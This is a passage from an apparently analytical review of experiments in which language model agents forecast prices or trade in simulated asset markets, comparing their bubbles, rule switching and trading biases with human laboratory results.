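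People's β averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and 0 under negative feedback. GPT-4's β estimates were close to both averages. GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people under positive feedback and hardly at all under negative feedback, though its median β was slightly above zero at low temperature. On this measure, both models reproduced the main difference in human behavior between the two kinds of market.

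The agents varied less than people did. Under positive feedback, the human participants fell into two groups, one that added the recent trend to the last price and one that adjusted its previous forecasts more gradually. The agents' estimates lay much closer together, and no separate group of agents started from the last price.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write in their results that all the agents appear to be naive under negative feedback, but in their discussion they call them "less naive and more obstinate". The arithmetic above rules out purely naive GPT-4 agents, since these would have needed far more than 15 periods to bring the price to 60. But a 10% weight on their own previous forecasts would have been enough to bring it there in that time, so they could still have been mostly naive. The convergence times also don't support the claim that the agents were more obstinate than people,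 because the human markets settled sooner and a little more obstinacy would have sped up the agents' markets.

These estimates cannot detect strategy switching, because the method fits one set of coefficients to each agent for the whole settled part of a run. The settled part begins once at least four of the six forecasts are within 5% of the price, so the method drops the rounds with the largest errors, when an agent has most reason to switch. With memory 1, GPT-4's forecasts under negative feedback never came close enough to the price, so there was nothing to estimate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also fitted the formula to entire runs and got broadly similar results, but they again used one set of coefficients per agent.

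The two kinds of market were run separately with different instructions, so the difference between them doesn't show that agents learned when to follow trends either. An agent advising an importer may have ignored trends because following them had led to poor forecasts, because the instructions described a market in which high forecasts lower the price, or because a price that has settled near 60 has no trend to follow. An experimenter could separate the effect of experience from that of the instructions by swapping the price equation halfway through a run and keeping the instructions the same.

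The models may also have a habit of following trends before they enter the market. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate too much when they forecast the returns of individual shares, which tend to reverse. Changing the prompt didn't easily stop the models from over-extrapolating. Forecasts don't affect prices in that task, so the models can't have picked up the habit from a market that rewarded it.

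### A bubble that burst

The estimates can't show switches, so we look next at a moment when the agents' behaviour visibly changed. In one GPT-3.5 market with positive feedback, the price rose for most of the run and then fell until the end. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues read the agents' stated reasons around the peak.

Through period 37, all six agents forecast higher prices. In period 38, agent 5 forecast a price above the current one but below its previous forecast, and the rise slowed. In period 39, agent 6 lowered its forecast by 2.5 and the rise stopped. Yet agent 6 explained its forecast by saying that the upward trend was continuing, and ended, "I predict the market price to rise further in the next period." Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to the randomness of replies at temperature 1. A cut of 2.5 by one of the six agents lowers the price by only about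 0.4, so the rise must already have been nearly over.

For a while, the agents' reasons did not match their forecasts. In period 41, most agents still gave optimistic reasons while their forecasts fell. In period 42, agent 4 expected a rebound and agent 5 expected a further decline, though both cited the same recent drop. Eventually all six agents' forecasts followed the price down. Someone looking for switches in the agents' explanations would have missed the turn. Agent 6's forecasts also contained a change that was just noise, which someone looking only at the forecasts might have recorded as a switch.

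The crash alone does not show that the agents gave up trend following. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the price equation has no built-in turning point, so prices could in principle keep rising as long as the agents forecast large enough increases. But a fixed trend rule can produce a turning point by itself. Suppose all six agents forecast the last price plus 0.9 times the last change, and the price has just risen by 5 to reach 60. Each new price comes out slightly below the average forecast, and the shortfall grows as the price moves away from 60. Ignoring random shocks, the price peaks at about 73 six periods later and then starts to fall. The same rule now predicts further falls. An agent that wrote "the trend is up" before the peak and "the trend is down" after it would have kept the same rule throughout.

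### A model that divides its weight between two rules

In *Generative Agents and Expectations*, Gusella and Vicario (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for its rule directly, instead of inferring it. They gave the model three numbers: the current price, the previous price and the current fundamental value. They then asked for the probability that it would choose a fundamentalist strategy and the probability that it would choose a trend-following one. They used monthly values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1990 to 2020, and averaged 50 replies for each month.

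The weight on the fundamentalist strategy was around 0.7 in the early 1990s and fell during the boom of the late 1990s. Trend following also dominated before the 2008 financial crisis, after which the fundamentalist strategy recovered. Economists report much the same pattern when they fit models with changing shares of fundamentalists and trend followers to market data.

But GPT-4o-mini could not have been choosing the strategy that had done better, because each call was independent and contained only that month's three numbers, with no record of how either strategy had performed. The weights changed because the market conditions in the prompt changed. The shares of two strategies can therefore rise and fall as they do in human data without recent success being the cause.

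Gusella and Vicario then held the current price at 1,333 and varied the other two numbers. When the price was below its fundamental value, GPT-4o-mini favoured the fundamentalist strategy whichever way the price was moving. When the price was above its fundamental value, trend following became more likely, especially if the price was falling. This looks like a fixed way of matching strategies to market conditions. The strategy labels were not entirely reliable. When asked for a trend follower's forecast while the price was below its fundamental value and falling, the model predicted a rise rather than a further fall.

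### Fifteen models in the asset market

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of models in a copy of the 2008 asset market, including its forecast limit of 1,000. This time the instructions gave the average dividend and the interest rate, so the agents could calculate the fundamental price. Each agent saw its last two replies, and the temperature was 1.

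Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They call an agent biased if a statistical test shows that its forecasts were systematically wrong. The table gives their measures of overpricing as prices, averaged over runs.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Mean price | Highest price | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
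| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0% | 65 | 78 | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 17 | 0% | 65 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 0% | 61 | 67 | 87% |
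| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| Gemma | 18 | 0% | 58 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles, and seven formed none, though most of their agents were biased. The last three in the table stayed at or very near 60. Earlier work had found only parts of this range. According to Saxena and colleagues, Muntoni (2025) found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and Wang, Xu and Zhang (2025) found that newer reasoning models behaved as fundamentalists.

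The bubble-forming models tend to have middling scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and to extrapolate strongly when Saxena and colleagues show them the same short series of rising prices. Weaker models extrapolate too cautiously to start a bubble, and the strongest generally calculate 60. This is a loose pattern because it comes from only 15 models, but one experiment gives firmer evidence about the cause. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. It formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on, but in none of the 40 runs with reasoning off and everything else the same, even though 90% of its agents were still biased in the runs without reasoning.

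So reasoning moved the price away from 60, even though the prompt contained everything needed to calculate that value. This seems to be partly because reasoning led the agents to extrapolate more ambitiously, such as by projecting a percentage growth rate instead of a constant rise. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but urged the agents to consider such methods, bubbles came back in 52% of 40 runs. GPT-4.1 often cited these steeper forms of extrapolation in its justifications, but it reduced the resulting numbers so much that its early forecasts amounted to continuing a straight line.

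Qwen3-14B comes closest to people on most of these measures, but its bubbles rise faster and fall more slowly than human ones. Human bubbles took 15.6 periods to peak on average, and the price then halved in 3.2. Qwen3-14B's took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to halve, and o3-mini's took 7.5 and 13.7. If every agent forecast the last price again, a price of 913 would take about 16 periods to halve, so o3-mini's agents may have been doing something close to that after the peak. The price rose far too fast for them to have been doing this before the peak.

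That would be a real change of rule, but recent success need not have caused it. An agent that tried to forecast more than 1,000 got a new line in its prompt stating the limit, so it learned that the price could not keep rising. That gave it a reason to change its beliefs about the market, whatever the old rule had earned. The points were also a poor guide to which rule was better during the boom. Qwen3-14B's prices rose by more than 100 a period on average, and any miss of 7 or more earned nothing, so a rule that missed by 20 earned the same as one that missed by 200. An agent could still compare rules by the size of their errors, as in the heuristic switching model.

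Saxena and colleagues repeated the runs for one model of each type, with memory set to 0, 2 and 4 and temperature to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in 56 of 58 runs, OLMO-Instruct never did, and Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 (mostly with a single run per setting). Unlike GPT-4 in 2024, these models behaved much the same when given none of their earlier replies, though the two markets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The models may work out the same rule again each round.

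### Why an agent that forecasts 60 has no reason to switch

If six copies of Gemini-3-Flash all forecast 60, the price is 60, so every forecast is exactly right and every agent earns the full 1,300 points. No other rule could have earned more, so an agent that compared its rule with every alternative would keep it.

An agent that departed from the shared forecast would earn less. If one agent forecast 70 every period while the other five stayed at 60, the price would rise only to about 61.6. The agent forecasting 70 would miss by 8.4 and earn nothing, while the others would still earn about 1,230 points each.

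Once the price has been 60 for several periods and the agent has forecast 60 throughout, its forecasts also don't reveal whether it is switching rules, because nearly every simple rule predicts 60. The last price is 60, the last change is zero, and the average past price is 60, so all four of Anufriev and Hommes's rules give that forecast. An agent that would never give up its calculation of 60 would therefore make the same forecasts in these markets as one that would drop it after a few large errors. The two can be told apart only if some of the other forecasters move the price, as happens in Saxena and colleagues' markets with different models.

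No published test of this kind seems to cover models released in late 2026. If stronger models keep calculating the fundamental price and act as if their copies will do the same, markets of copies will provide even less evidence about whether those models switch strategies.

### How alike the copies are

In a heuristic switching model, a better rule spreads because some agents adopt it before others. This requires agents to differ, and copies of one model have few sources of difference. Saxena and colleagues measured how much the copies differed by splitting the average squared forecast error into two parts. The dispersion error measures how far forecasts lie from their average, and the common error measures how far that average lies from the price. If two agents forecast 58 and 66 and the price is 60, their squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20. The average forecast is 62, so the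 dispersion error is 16 and the common error is 4.

Copies of every model except Gemini-3-Flash disagreed to some extent (dispersion was above zero). But in four of the five models that formed bubbles, all except o3-mini, the common error was larger than the dispersion, so the agents mostly made the same error. Human markets show a similar mix of disagreement and shared error, so on this measure the copies are not strikingly uniform.

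Markets made up of copies of one model vary less from run to run than human markets do. Human groups given identical instructions can produce quite different price patterns. Of the 15 models, only Qwen3-32B produced bubbles in some runs but not others. Each of the other 14 produced a bubble either in every run or in none. Small differences between copies usually averaged out instead of changing how the market's prices developed.

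Using copies of one model could affect switching even if individual agents respond to recent errors. Six copies that read nearly the same price history may switch to the same forecasting rule at about the same time, so the share of agents using it would jump instead of growing over several periods as it does among people. The six changes would together move the price, so the rule's past errors would be a poor guide to how it would perform after the switch.

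## Forecasting markets that mix different models

An agent that forecasts 60 among copies of itself is always right, so it has no reason to try anything else. Testing whether it would give up that forecast requires putting it among agents that push the price elsewhere. If the other five forecast 70 in every period, the price is about 67.9, so the agent at 60 misses by 7.9 and earns nothing, while the others earn about 1,187 points each. Saxena and colleagues ran markets of this kind for the same April 2026 paper, and these are the closest existing test of whether language model agents drop a forecasting rule that has stopped earning points. The prompt gave each agent its latest period's earnings and its running total, so an agent whose rule had failed could see that it had earned nothing that period.

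### Six models in one market

In one of these markets, each of the six agents ran on a different model. When all the agents in a market run on the same model, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always form bubbles, while R1-Llama and Gemma never do, though most of their agents are biased. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast 60 or very close to it. Saxena and colleagues ran the mixed market 50 times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed, and another 37 times at lower temperatures.

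| Outcome | Temperature 0.3 (20 runs) | Temperature 0.7 (17 runs) | Temperature 1 (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble, price steady | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| No bubble, some volatility | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Bubble, volatile first half | 45% | 12% | 30% |
| Bubble, volatile second half | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Bubble, volatile throughout | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| All runs with a bubble | 55% | 41% | 52% |

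Bubbles formed about half the time, although only two of the six models form them among their own copies. This variation makes the mixed market more like the human markets than the markets of copies, which almost always had the same outcome from run to run. Lowering the temperature didn't make the outcome predictable, which suggests that the differences between the models matter more than the randomness of each reply. Saxena and colleagues varied memory only in markets of copies, so it is not known whether a mixed market would behave differently if the agents saw more or fewer of their old replies.

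They also cite the six runs in which a bubble came late as evidence that a calm market can still become unstable. But their definition of calm is loose. The first half of such a run counts as calm if its standard deviation is 100 or less, which is a high limit for a share worth 60.

This is only one combination of models, and others may behave differently. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents trade shares instead of only forecasting. Prices in some mixed markets were much closer to the fundamental value than when the more bubble-prone model traded alone, while prices in other mixed markets were about as far from it.

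### Why some agents must have stopped forecasting 60

The price equation itself proves that at least one of the two fundamentalist models changed its forecasts. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60, and the other four had all forecast 1,000, the most the program accepts. The average forecast would have been

(2 × 60 + 4 × 1,000) / 6 = 686.7

and the price

(686.7 + 3) / 1.05 = 656.8

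Saxena and colleagues give this limit as 654.5, a difference that doesn't affect the argument, and report that actual prices went well above it. At least one of the two models must therefore have moved away from 60. One could be enough, because one agent at 60 and five at 1,000 give a price of 806, so only a price above 806 would prove that both had moved.

The limit also makes it easier to explain the bubbles without adaptation, because it assumes that R1-Llama and Gemma forecast the maximum. If those two had also stayed near 60, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think would have had to push the price up by themselves. Each would have had to forecast 186 to hold the price at 100, and 816 to hold it at 300. Even an aggressive trend follower rarely extrapolates that far, so the bubbles probably required some of the other four models to raise their forecasts long before the price reached 657.

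Saxena and colleagues offer a second, much weaker piece of evidence for adaptation. In the six-model market, the common error, meaning the squared gap between the average forecast and the price, makes up 41% of the average squared error, which they take as a sign that the agents coordinate to some extent. But agents that ignore each other completely can produce the same figure. Suppose three agents forecast 60, three forecast 300 and the price turns out to be 80. The average forecast is 180, which is 100 from the price, so the common error is 100² = 10,000. Each forecast is 120 from the average, so the dispersion error is 120² = 14,400, and the common error is 41% of the total.

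The price limit is therefore the better evidence, but it shows only that at least one participant's forecasts rose above 60, not which new rule that participant adopted or why.

### One different agent among five Qwen3-14B agents

To observe a single agent more clearly, Saxena and colleagues filled five places with Qwen3-14B and gave the sixth to either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini. All of these markets produced a bubble. With either model, the sixth agent began by forecasting the fundamental price and then switched to following the trend.

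They did not do so equally well. The table gives average earnings per period, out of a possible 1,300 points.

| Sixth agent | Its own earnings | Earnings of the Qwen3-14B agents | Effect on the market's swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | Larger |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | Smaller |

Over 15 runs, Gemini-3-Flash earned 38% more than the Qwen3-14B agents in its market. GPT-5 Mini changed its forecasting rule but still earned 21% less than the other agents in its market, which had been extrapolating from the start. The difference between these two models, each the sixth agent in its market, is significant at the 0.001 level.

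The points are harder to interpret. An agent that was exactly right in 41% of periods and missed by 7 or more in the rest would average 535.5. On the same assumption, GPT-5 Mini's average corresponds to being exactly right in 25% of periods. At the height of a bubble, prices move so much that nearly every forecast earns nothing, so these averages probably depend mostly on the quieter periods. One agent could therefore earn more than another without forecasting the boom any better.

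Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the other agents, but "exploiting" is a strong word for a task in which each agent's earnings depend only on its own accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash can reduce Qwen3-14B's earnings only by making the price harder for it to predict. The Qwen3-14B agents earned about 4% less with Gemini-3-Flash in the market than with GPT-5 Mini, a small loss that fits the larger swings.

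One agent can change the price swings because the others extrapolate from the price changes it causes. Suppose five agents extrapolate price changes and a sixth raises its forecast by 100. The price immediately rises by about 16, and the other five then forecast a further rise. A cautious sixth agent reduces the price changes that the others extrapolate from.

No replication of these mixed markets seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest later work is *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), which studies model advantage and herding among language model agents in the minority game, where players win by choosing the less popular of two options. Gemini-3-Flash's lead might depend on being the only agent of its kind in the market, but Saxena and colleagues' design has a place for only one sixth agent, so it can't test this.

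### Two routes away from 60

The agents' written reasons for their forecasts suggest that the two models came to follow trends in different ways. GPT-5 Mini started from the fundamental price, then blended it with the trend, and ended with extrapolation alone. Along the way it tended to average several conservative methods. This would explain both its damping effect and its low earnings, since an average of 60 and a steep trend lags behind a rising price.

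Gemini-3-Flash soon began to model its five opponents in the market. It worked out how they seemed to be forecasting, predicted their next forecasts, and based its own forecast on those predictions.

Tomorrow's price depends on what everyone will forecast tomorrow. Predicting those forecasts helps an agent little unless it also knows, at least roughly, how they become a price. An agent that expects tomorrow's average forecast to be 500 should forecast (500 + 3)/1.05, or about 479. If it forecast 500 instead, it would miss by 21 and earn nothing.

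An agent's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why it acted. The GPT-3.5 agent, for example, cut its forecast while predicting a further rise. Here the earnings and the effects on the market are at least consistent with the stated reasons. But Saxena and colleagues based their description of the two routes on reading the agents' replies, and they don't count how many agents in each group took each route.

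### How far this resembles heuristic switching

Saxena and colleagues compare both changes to heuristic switching models. In their account, the agents recognised that fundamentalist forecasts were not earning well, and "a form of natural selection" then took place among the available rules. They also note that the agents resemble a participant in Anufriev and Hommes who stopped forecasting 60 and began following the trend.

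Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both switched from a rule with large recent errors to one with smaller errors, as expected if agents respond to recent success. This counts against the idea that they are simply fundamentalists, although they look that way in markets made up only of their own copies.

It is much less clear whether recent success caused the change. Saxena and colleagues did not fit a switching model to the forecasts, so there is no estimate of how strongly or how quickly either agent responded to a rule's past errors. Here too, bad earnings come with new information. When the price is 75, the agent forecasting 60 loses its points, but it also learns that the others are not forecasting 60. An agent that only updated its view of the others would stop forecasting 60 at about the same time.

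An experimenter could separate the effect of earnings from that of price information by changing the pay. In one set of runs, the agent would earn points for accuracy. In another, it would earn 1,300 points every period whatever it forecast, and would be told so. The price information would be the same in both. If the agent moved away from 60 just as quickly under fixed pay, earnings would not explain the change, though the agent might still be aiming for accuracy because it was instructed to forecast well.

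Gemini-3-Flash's reasoning fits the heuristic switching model worst. That model scores each rule by its past performance, regardless of why the rule worked. Gemini-3-Flash apparently predicted what the others would do and computed a response, which it could have done even if trend following had no past record. GPT-5 Mini's reasoning fits better, because its gradual movement from one rule to another resembles the changing shares of rules in the model. But an agent that became steadily more convinced that the others were trend followers would give the same sequence of reasons.

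Rational expectations could also explain the change. As Saxena and colleagues point out, an agent with rational expectations would forecast 60 among other fundamentalists and follow the trend among five trend followers, because that is where the price goes in each case. Rational forecasting and heuristic switching therefore predict the same change here, but they differ on how accurate the agent becomes. A fully rational sixth agent would anticipate Qwen3-14B's forecasts and earn close to 1,300 points a period, but neither model earned half of that.

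### Estimating intensity of choice and inertia

A researcher could test the switching model directly against the forecasts from these markets. The researcher would first list the candidate rules: the fundamental price, the last price, weak and strong trend following, and extrapolation by a constant percentage, which the reasoning models often use. The researcher would then give each rule a score *u<sub>h</sub>* in every period, as in the human markets.

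When an agent blends rules, as GPT-5 Mini did, the shares in the switching formula can serve as the weights in the blend. The researcher looks for the values of β (intensity of choice), δ (inertia) and η (memory) that bring the weighted forecast closest to the agent's actual forecast. Anufriev and Hommes used a similar method to fit market prices rather than one agent's forecasts.

An agent that jumps between rules needs a version with probabilities. If it used rule *k* in the last period, then

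P(change to rule *h*) = (1 − δ) exp(β*u<sub>h</sub>*) / *Z*

and it stays with rule *k* with the remaining probability. The rule in use is hidden, but each forecast gives a clue to it, and standard methods for hidden states can estimate the parameters from the whole sequence.

The agents' written reasons could provide more evidence. Saxena and colleagues used a language model, Gemma3-27B, to label replies by whether the agent anchored its forecast on a fundamental price. Its labels agreed closely with a human reader's on 200 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Labels this reliable could be used to identify the period in which each agent moved away from 60. Requiring the agents to name their rule would be simpler still. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* does something similar by having simulated traders choose a trading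 style at set intervals. It also tells them how many agents use each style, which a test of recent success should leave out because an agent might switch just to join the majority.

β would be the hardest parameter to pin down. Take a period early in the run when the price is 64, so the fundamental rule has missed by 4, and suppose trend following has missed by 2. With β = 0.4, an agent that reconsiders and chooses between these two rules picks trend following 99% of the time. With β = 0.04, it does so 62% of the time. Observing such choices would tell the two values apart. Once the price is 100 and the misses are 40 and 20, both values predict trend following with near certainty. Nearly all the information about β is therefore in the first few periods, before the price has gone far, and later data can show only that β is not tiny. A similar problem arose in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with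 Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), where the fitted counterpart of β mostly sat just below its upper limit.

The predicted choice also depends on how the agent scores the rules. If it uses points, a rule that misses by 40 and one that misses by 20 both score zero, so the formula predicts a random choice between them in the middle of a boom. An agent that reliably chose trend following at that stage would have to be using the size of its errors or something else in the price history.

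Inertia is easier to estimate, because the delay before an agent leaves 60 reveals it fairly directly. Suppose trend following is clearly ahead and agents take three periods on average to adopt it. If everyone who reconsiders switches, a third of them reconsider in each period, and δ is about 0.67. With 15 runs, the standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish the agents from Anufriev and Hommes's benchmark of 0.9 for people, but not from the median of about 0.77 they found when they fitted each human market separately. Long memory can also cause delay, as it can in people, so η would have to be estimated at the same time.

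Finally, the switching model needs to be compared with two alternatives. The first is a rule in which the weight on trend following depends only on the current price, the previous price and the fundamental price. GPT-4o-mini shifted between strategies when Gusella and Vicario gave it only those three numbers and no record of past results. The second is the opponent-modelling forecast derived above, using the average forecast expected from the five Qwen3-14B agents. If either alternative predicts the sixth agent's forecasts as well as the switching model does, the rules' past errors add nothing to the explanation. Markets with large bubbles may not be the best ones for this comparison, because in the human markets with the same limit of 1,000, a fixed strong trend rule fitted about as well as switching did. In one of those markets, the switching model put over 90% of the weight on that rule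 after 25 periods.

### What the models already knew

The human experiment was published in 2008, so a model's training data may include descriptions of it. This threatens the test because an agent could change its forecasts based on what it learned in training about how the experiment usually ends, rather than on anything in the market.

To check for such knowledge, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' written reasons for words such as the original authors' names, "learning-to-forecast" and "laboratory". They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment the instructions came from, what its main result was, and how high the bubbles went, repeating each question five times.

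| Model | Telltale words in its reasons | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Knew the height of the bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | No | No | Yes | No |
| The other ten | No | No | No | No |

The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 replies, usually where o3 was working out how to maximise its earnings. Gemini-3-Flash used "previous results" and "Rational Expectations" fewer than 11 times each. Six copies of a model produce exactly 1,800 replies in six runs of 50 periods, so these counts probably come from markets made up of copies of one model, not from the markets in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its rule.

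In the market with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its prompt. It may have remembered the equation from the published paper, or worked out most of it from ordinary finance. For a share to yield the same 5% as the bank, it must cost the sum of next period's expected price and the dividend, divided by 1.05. According to the instructions, higher forecasts also mean more demand. Either way, Gemini-3-Flash knew enough to calculate a price from a guess about the others' forecasts, and Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing how to do this. Part of Gemini-3-Flash's lead in earnings could come from this knowledge rather than from better learning during the run.

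Saxena and colleagues reply that prior knowledge doesn't drive their main results. Even when told that bubbles form, the models generally guessed a height between 100 and 300, far below the true figure of nearly 1,000. None of them reproduced the human results exactly. Gemini-3-Flash did not assume that a bubble would come, and they think it used its knowledge as an experienced trader would, while still responding to the market. They accept that prior knowledge limits which models can stand in for people. For example, o3 forms bubbles but has prior knowledge of the experiment. Qwen3-14B, which comes closest to the human results, shows no sign of such knowledge.

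This reply deals well with the possibility that the models were replaying a memorized price path, but it is less convincing about whether they had memorized the experiment's main result. A model that can't reproduce the size of the bubbles may still have memorized that people in this experiment follow trends and drive the price away from 60. After only a few rising prices, it could identify that kind of market and change its rule without learning anything from its earnings. Both models that Saxena and colleagues tried as the sixth agent could name the experiment and its main result.

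On the other hand, both models started at 60 every time and stayed at or near it among their own copies. Knowledge of the experiment was therefore not enough to make them follow trends. They did so only after the price moved, so they were at least using the market's history to identify which kind of market they were in.

Gusella and Vicario extend this worry from one experiment to the theory of switching. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's choices between fundamentalist and trend-following strategies may match the economic literature because the model was trained on it. They gave the model only three numbers at a time, partly to keep it from connecting the numbers to published findings. A model that has memorised much of the S&P 500's history might still identify the month from two successive values.

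An experimenter can guard against agents remembering published results by disguising the task. A new cover story, with an interest rate of 4% and an average dividend of 2, would move the fundamental price to 50 and make the published paper harder to recognise. Changing how the market works would be safer, because a remembered result would then be wrong. For example, five programmed agents could follow the trend for 20 periods and then forecast the fundamental price for the rest of the run. An agent relying on what it had read about bubbles would keep extrapolating for too long, while one that followed recent success would go back to the fundamental price after a few bad periods.

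## Simulated stock trading

An agent in the forecasting markets only predicts a price, but a trading agent must also use its estimate to place buy or sell orders. Its cash and shares carry over to the next round, so an early purchase limits what it can do later. It also has a record of what it paid, so it may treat a share that has gained value differently from one that has lost value, although the purchase price doesn't affect what the share will earn from now on.

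Unlike forecasting, where six agents can all earn full points in the same round, trading only moves cash and shares between agents, so one agent's trading profit is another's loss.

The human benchmark is an experiment that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. People traded a share whose dividend odds they knew, but prices still rose above the share's fundamental value, which is the expected worth of its remaining dividends, and then crashed. Such bubbles are also common in later versions. In the original design, the fundamental value falls as fewer dividends remain. The two main experiments with language model agents use a simpler variant in which it stays constant.

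### A share worth 14

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each agent 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the program bought back every share for 14. Because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the fundamental price was 14 in every period. The agents submitted orders each period, and the program chose the single price at which the most shares would change hands.

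Each language model market held 20 copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about one unit of 14. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble that ended below 14, and GPT-3.5 produced a steady rise with no crash. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14 and then recovered. Henning and colleagues also ran 19 markets with about 18 people each, and none of them had a fall and recovery that large. The price in the human markets averaged 31 and reached 102, so even the language model markets that strayed furthest from 14 deviated much less.

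They then put four agents of each model into one market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the other, which peaked lower than the average human market.

The agents had little reason to change strategy in these markets. At a price of 14, shares and cash both earn 5% on average, so no split between them earns more on average than any other. An agent that never traded would have ended the 30 periods with about 674 units on average (432 from its cash, 186 from dividends and the interest on them, and 56 from the buyback). In the mixed markets, average final holdings ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, a difference of only about 3%.

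When prices do rise, recent success can encourage speculation. At a price of 20, a share needs to rise only to 20.3 to match the interest on cash, and an agent that bought during a boom has probably seen larger rises. *Learning in Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Moinas and Pouget, 2018) uses Camerer and Ho's learning model to study traders who learn from how well their past actions paid. These traders at first become more willing to speculate, and bubbles disappear only in the long run. Language model agents that learned this way from three practice rounds would still be near the start of this process. A price that stays at 14 from the beginning therefore more likely comes from agents that calculated the value than from agents that learned it through losses.

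### Fourteen models and larger bubbles

Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui ran nearly the same market for 20 periods in *Dissecting AI Trading*, released in April 2026, and found much larger bubbles with some models. The table gives the mean squared gap between the price and 14 when all 20 agents used the same model. A figure of 25 means the price was typically about 5 units off.

| Model | Henning and colleagues (2025) | Ouyang and Sui (2026) |
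|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 0.05 |
| Cogito V2 | | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 235B | | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | | 0.35 |
| Grok 3 | | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 27.3 |
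| Gemini 2.0 Flash | | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | | 106.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 113.8 |

(GPT-3.5's 26.4 is hard to square with its reported average price of 16.5, which with the reported spread would give about 7.)

A newer version of a model can behave quite differently. Llama 3.1 produced the largest bubbles, while Llama 3.3, a model of the same size from the same company, priced the share almost exactly right.

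Ouyang and Sui also asked the agents for price forecasts, which extrapolated recent returns. After a 10% rise in the latest period, the agents' expected return over ten periods, the longest horizon, was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Ouyang and Sui say the agents gave the most weight to the most recent returns, but in the nearest forecast the latest return had a smaller weight (0.12) than the two before it (0.21 and 0.18). These results are averages over all models and periods, so they can't show whether individual agents switched strategies.

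The agents' trades followed their forecasts. An agent that expected a return 10 percentage points higher in the nearest period was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with a 2021 survey-based study in which investors' portfolios responded only weakly to their stated expectations. The contrast is plausible, but it compares laboratory orders with real portfolios. It may also be partly due to the reply format, in which the agent writes its forecast just before its orders. Models don't always act on sound beliefs. In the investment experiment of *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, irrelevant cues changed the recommendations of GPT models up to GPT-5.4, although the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct.

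### Selling winners and holding losers

People tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui report the same effect in their agents. When the market price was above the average price an agent had paid, the agent was 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to offer more shares for sale than it bid for, controlling for period and market. The effect is statistically clear but small, and adding the agent's own forecasts as a control barely changed it.

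Selling at a gain may have little to do with purchase prices. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the four initial shares at 14, which is also the fundamental price. An agent that has bought nothing since then shows a gain exactly when the share is overpriced, which is also when an agent that trades on value would sell. To separate the effects of purchase price and value, an experimenter could give some agents their first shares at a recorded cost of 10 and others at 18, and keep everything else the same. An agent that looks only at value would trade the same way at either cost.

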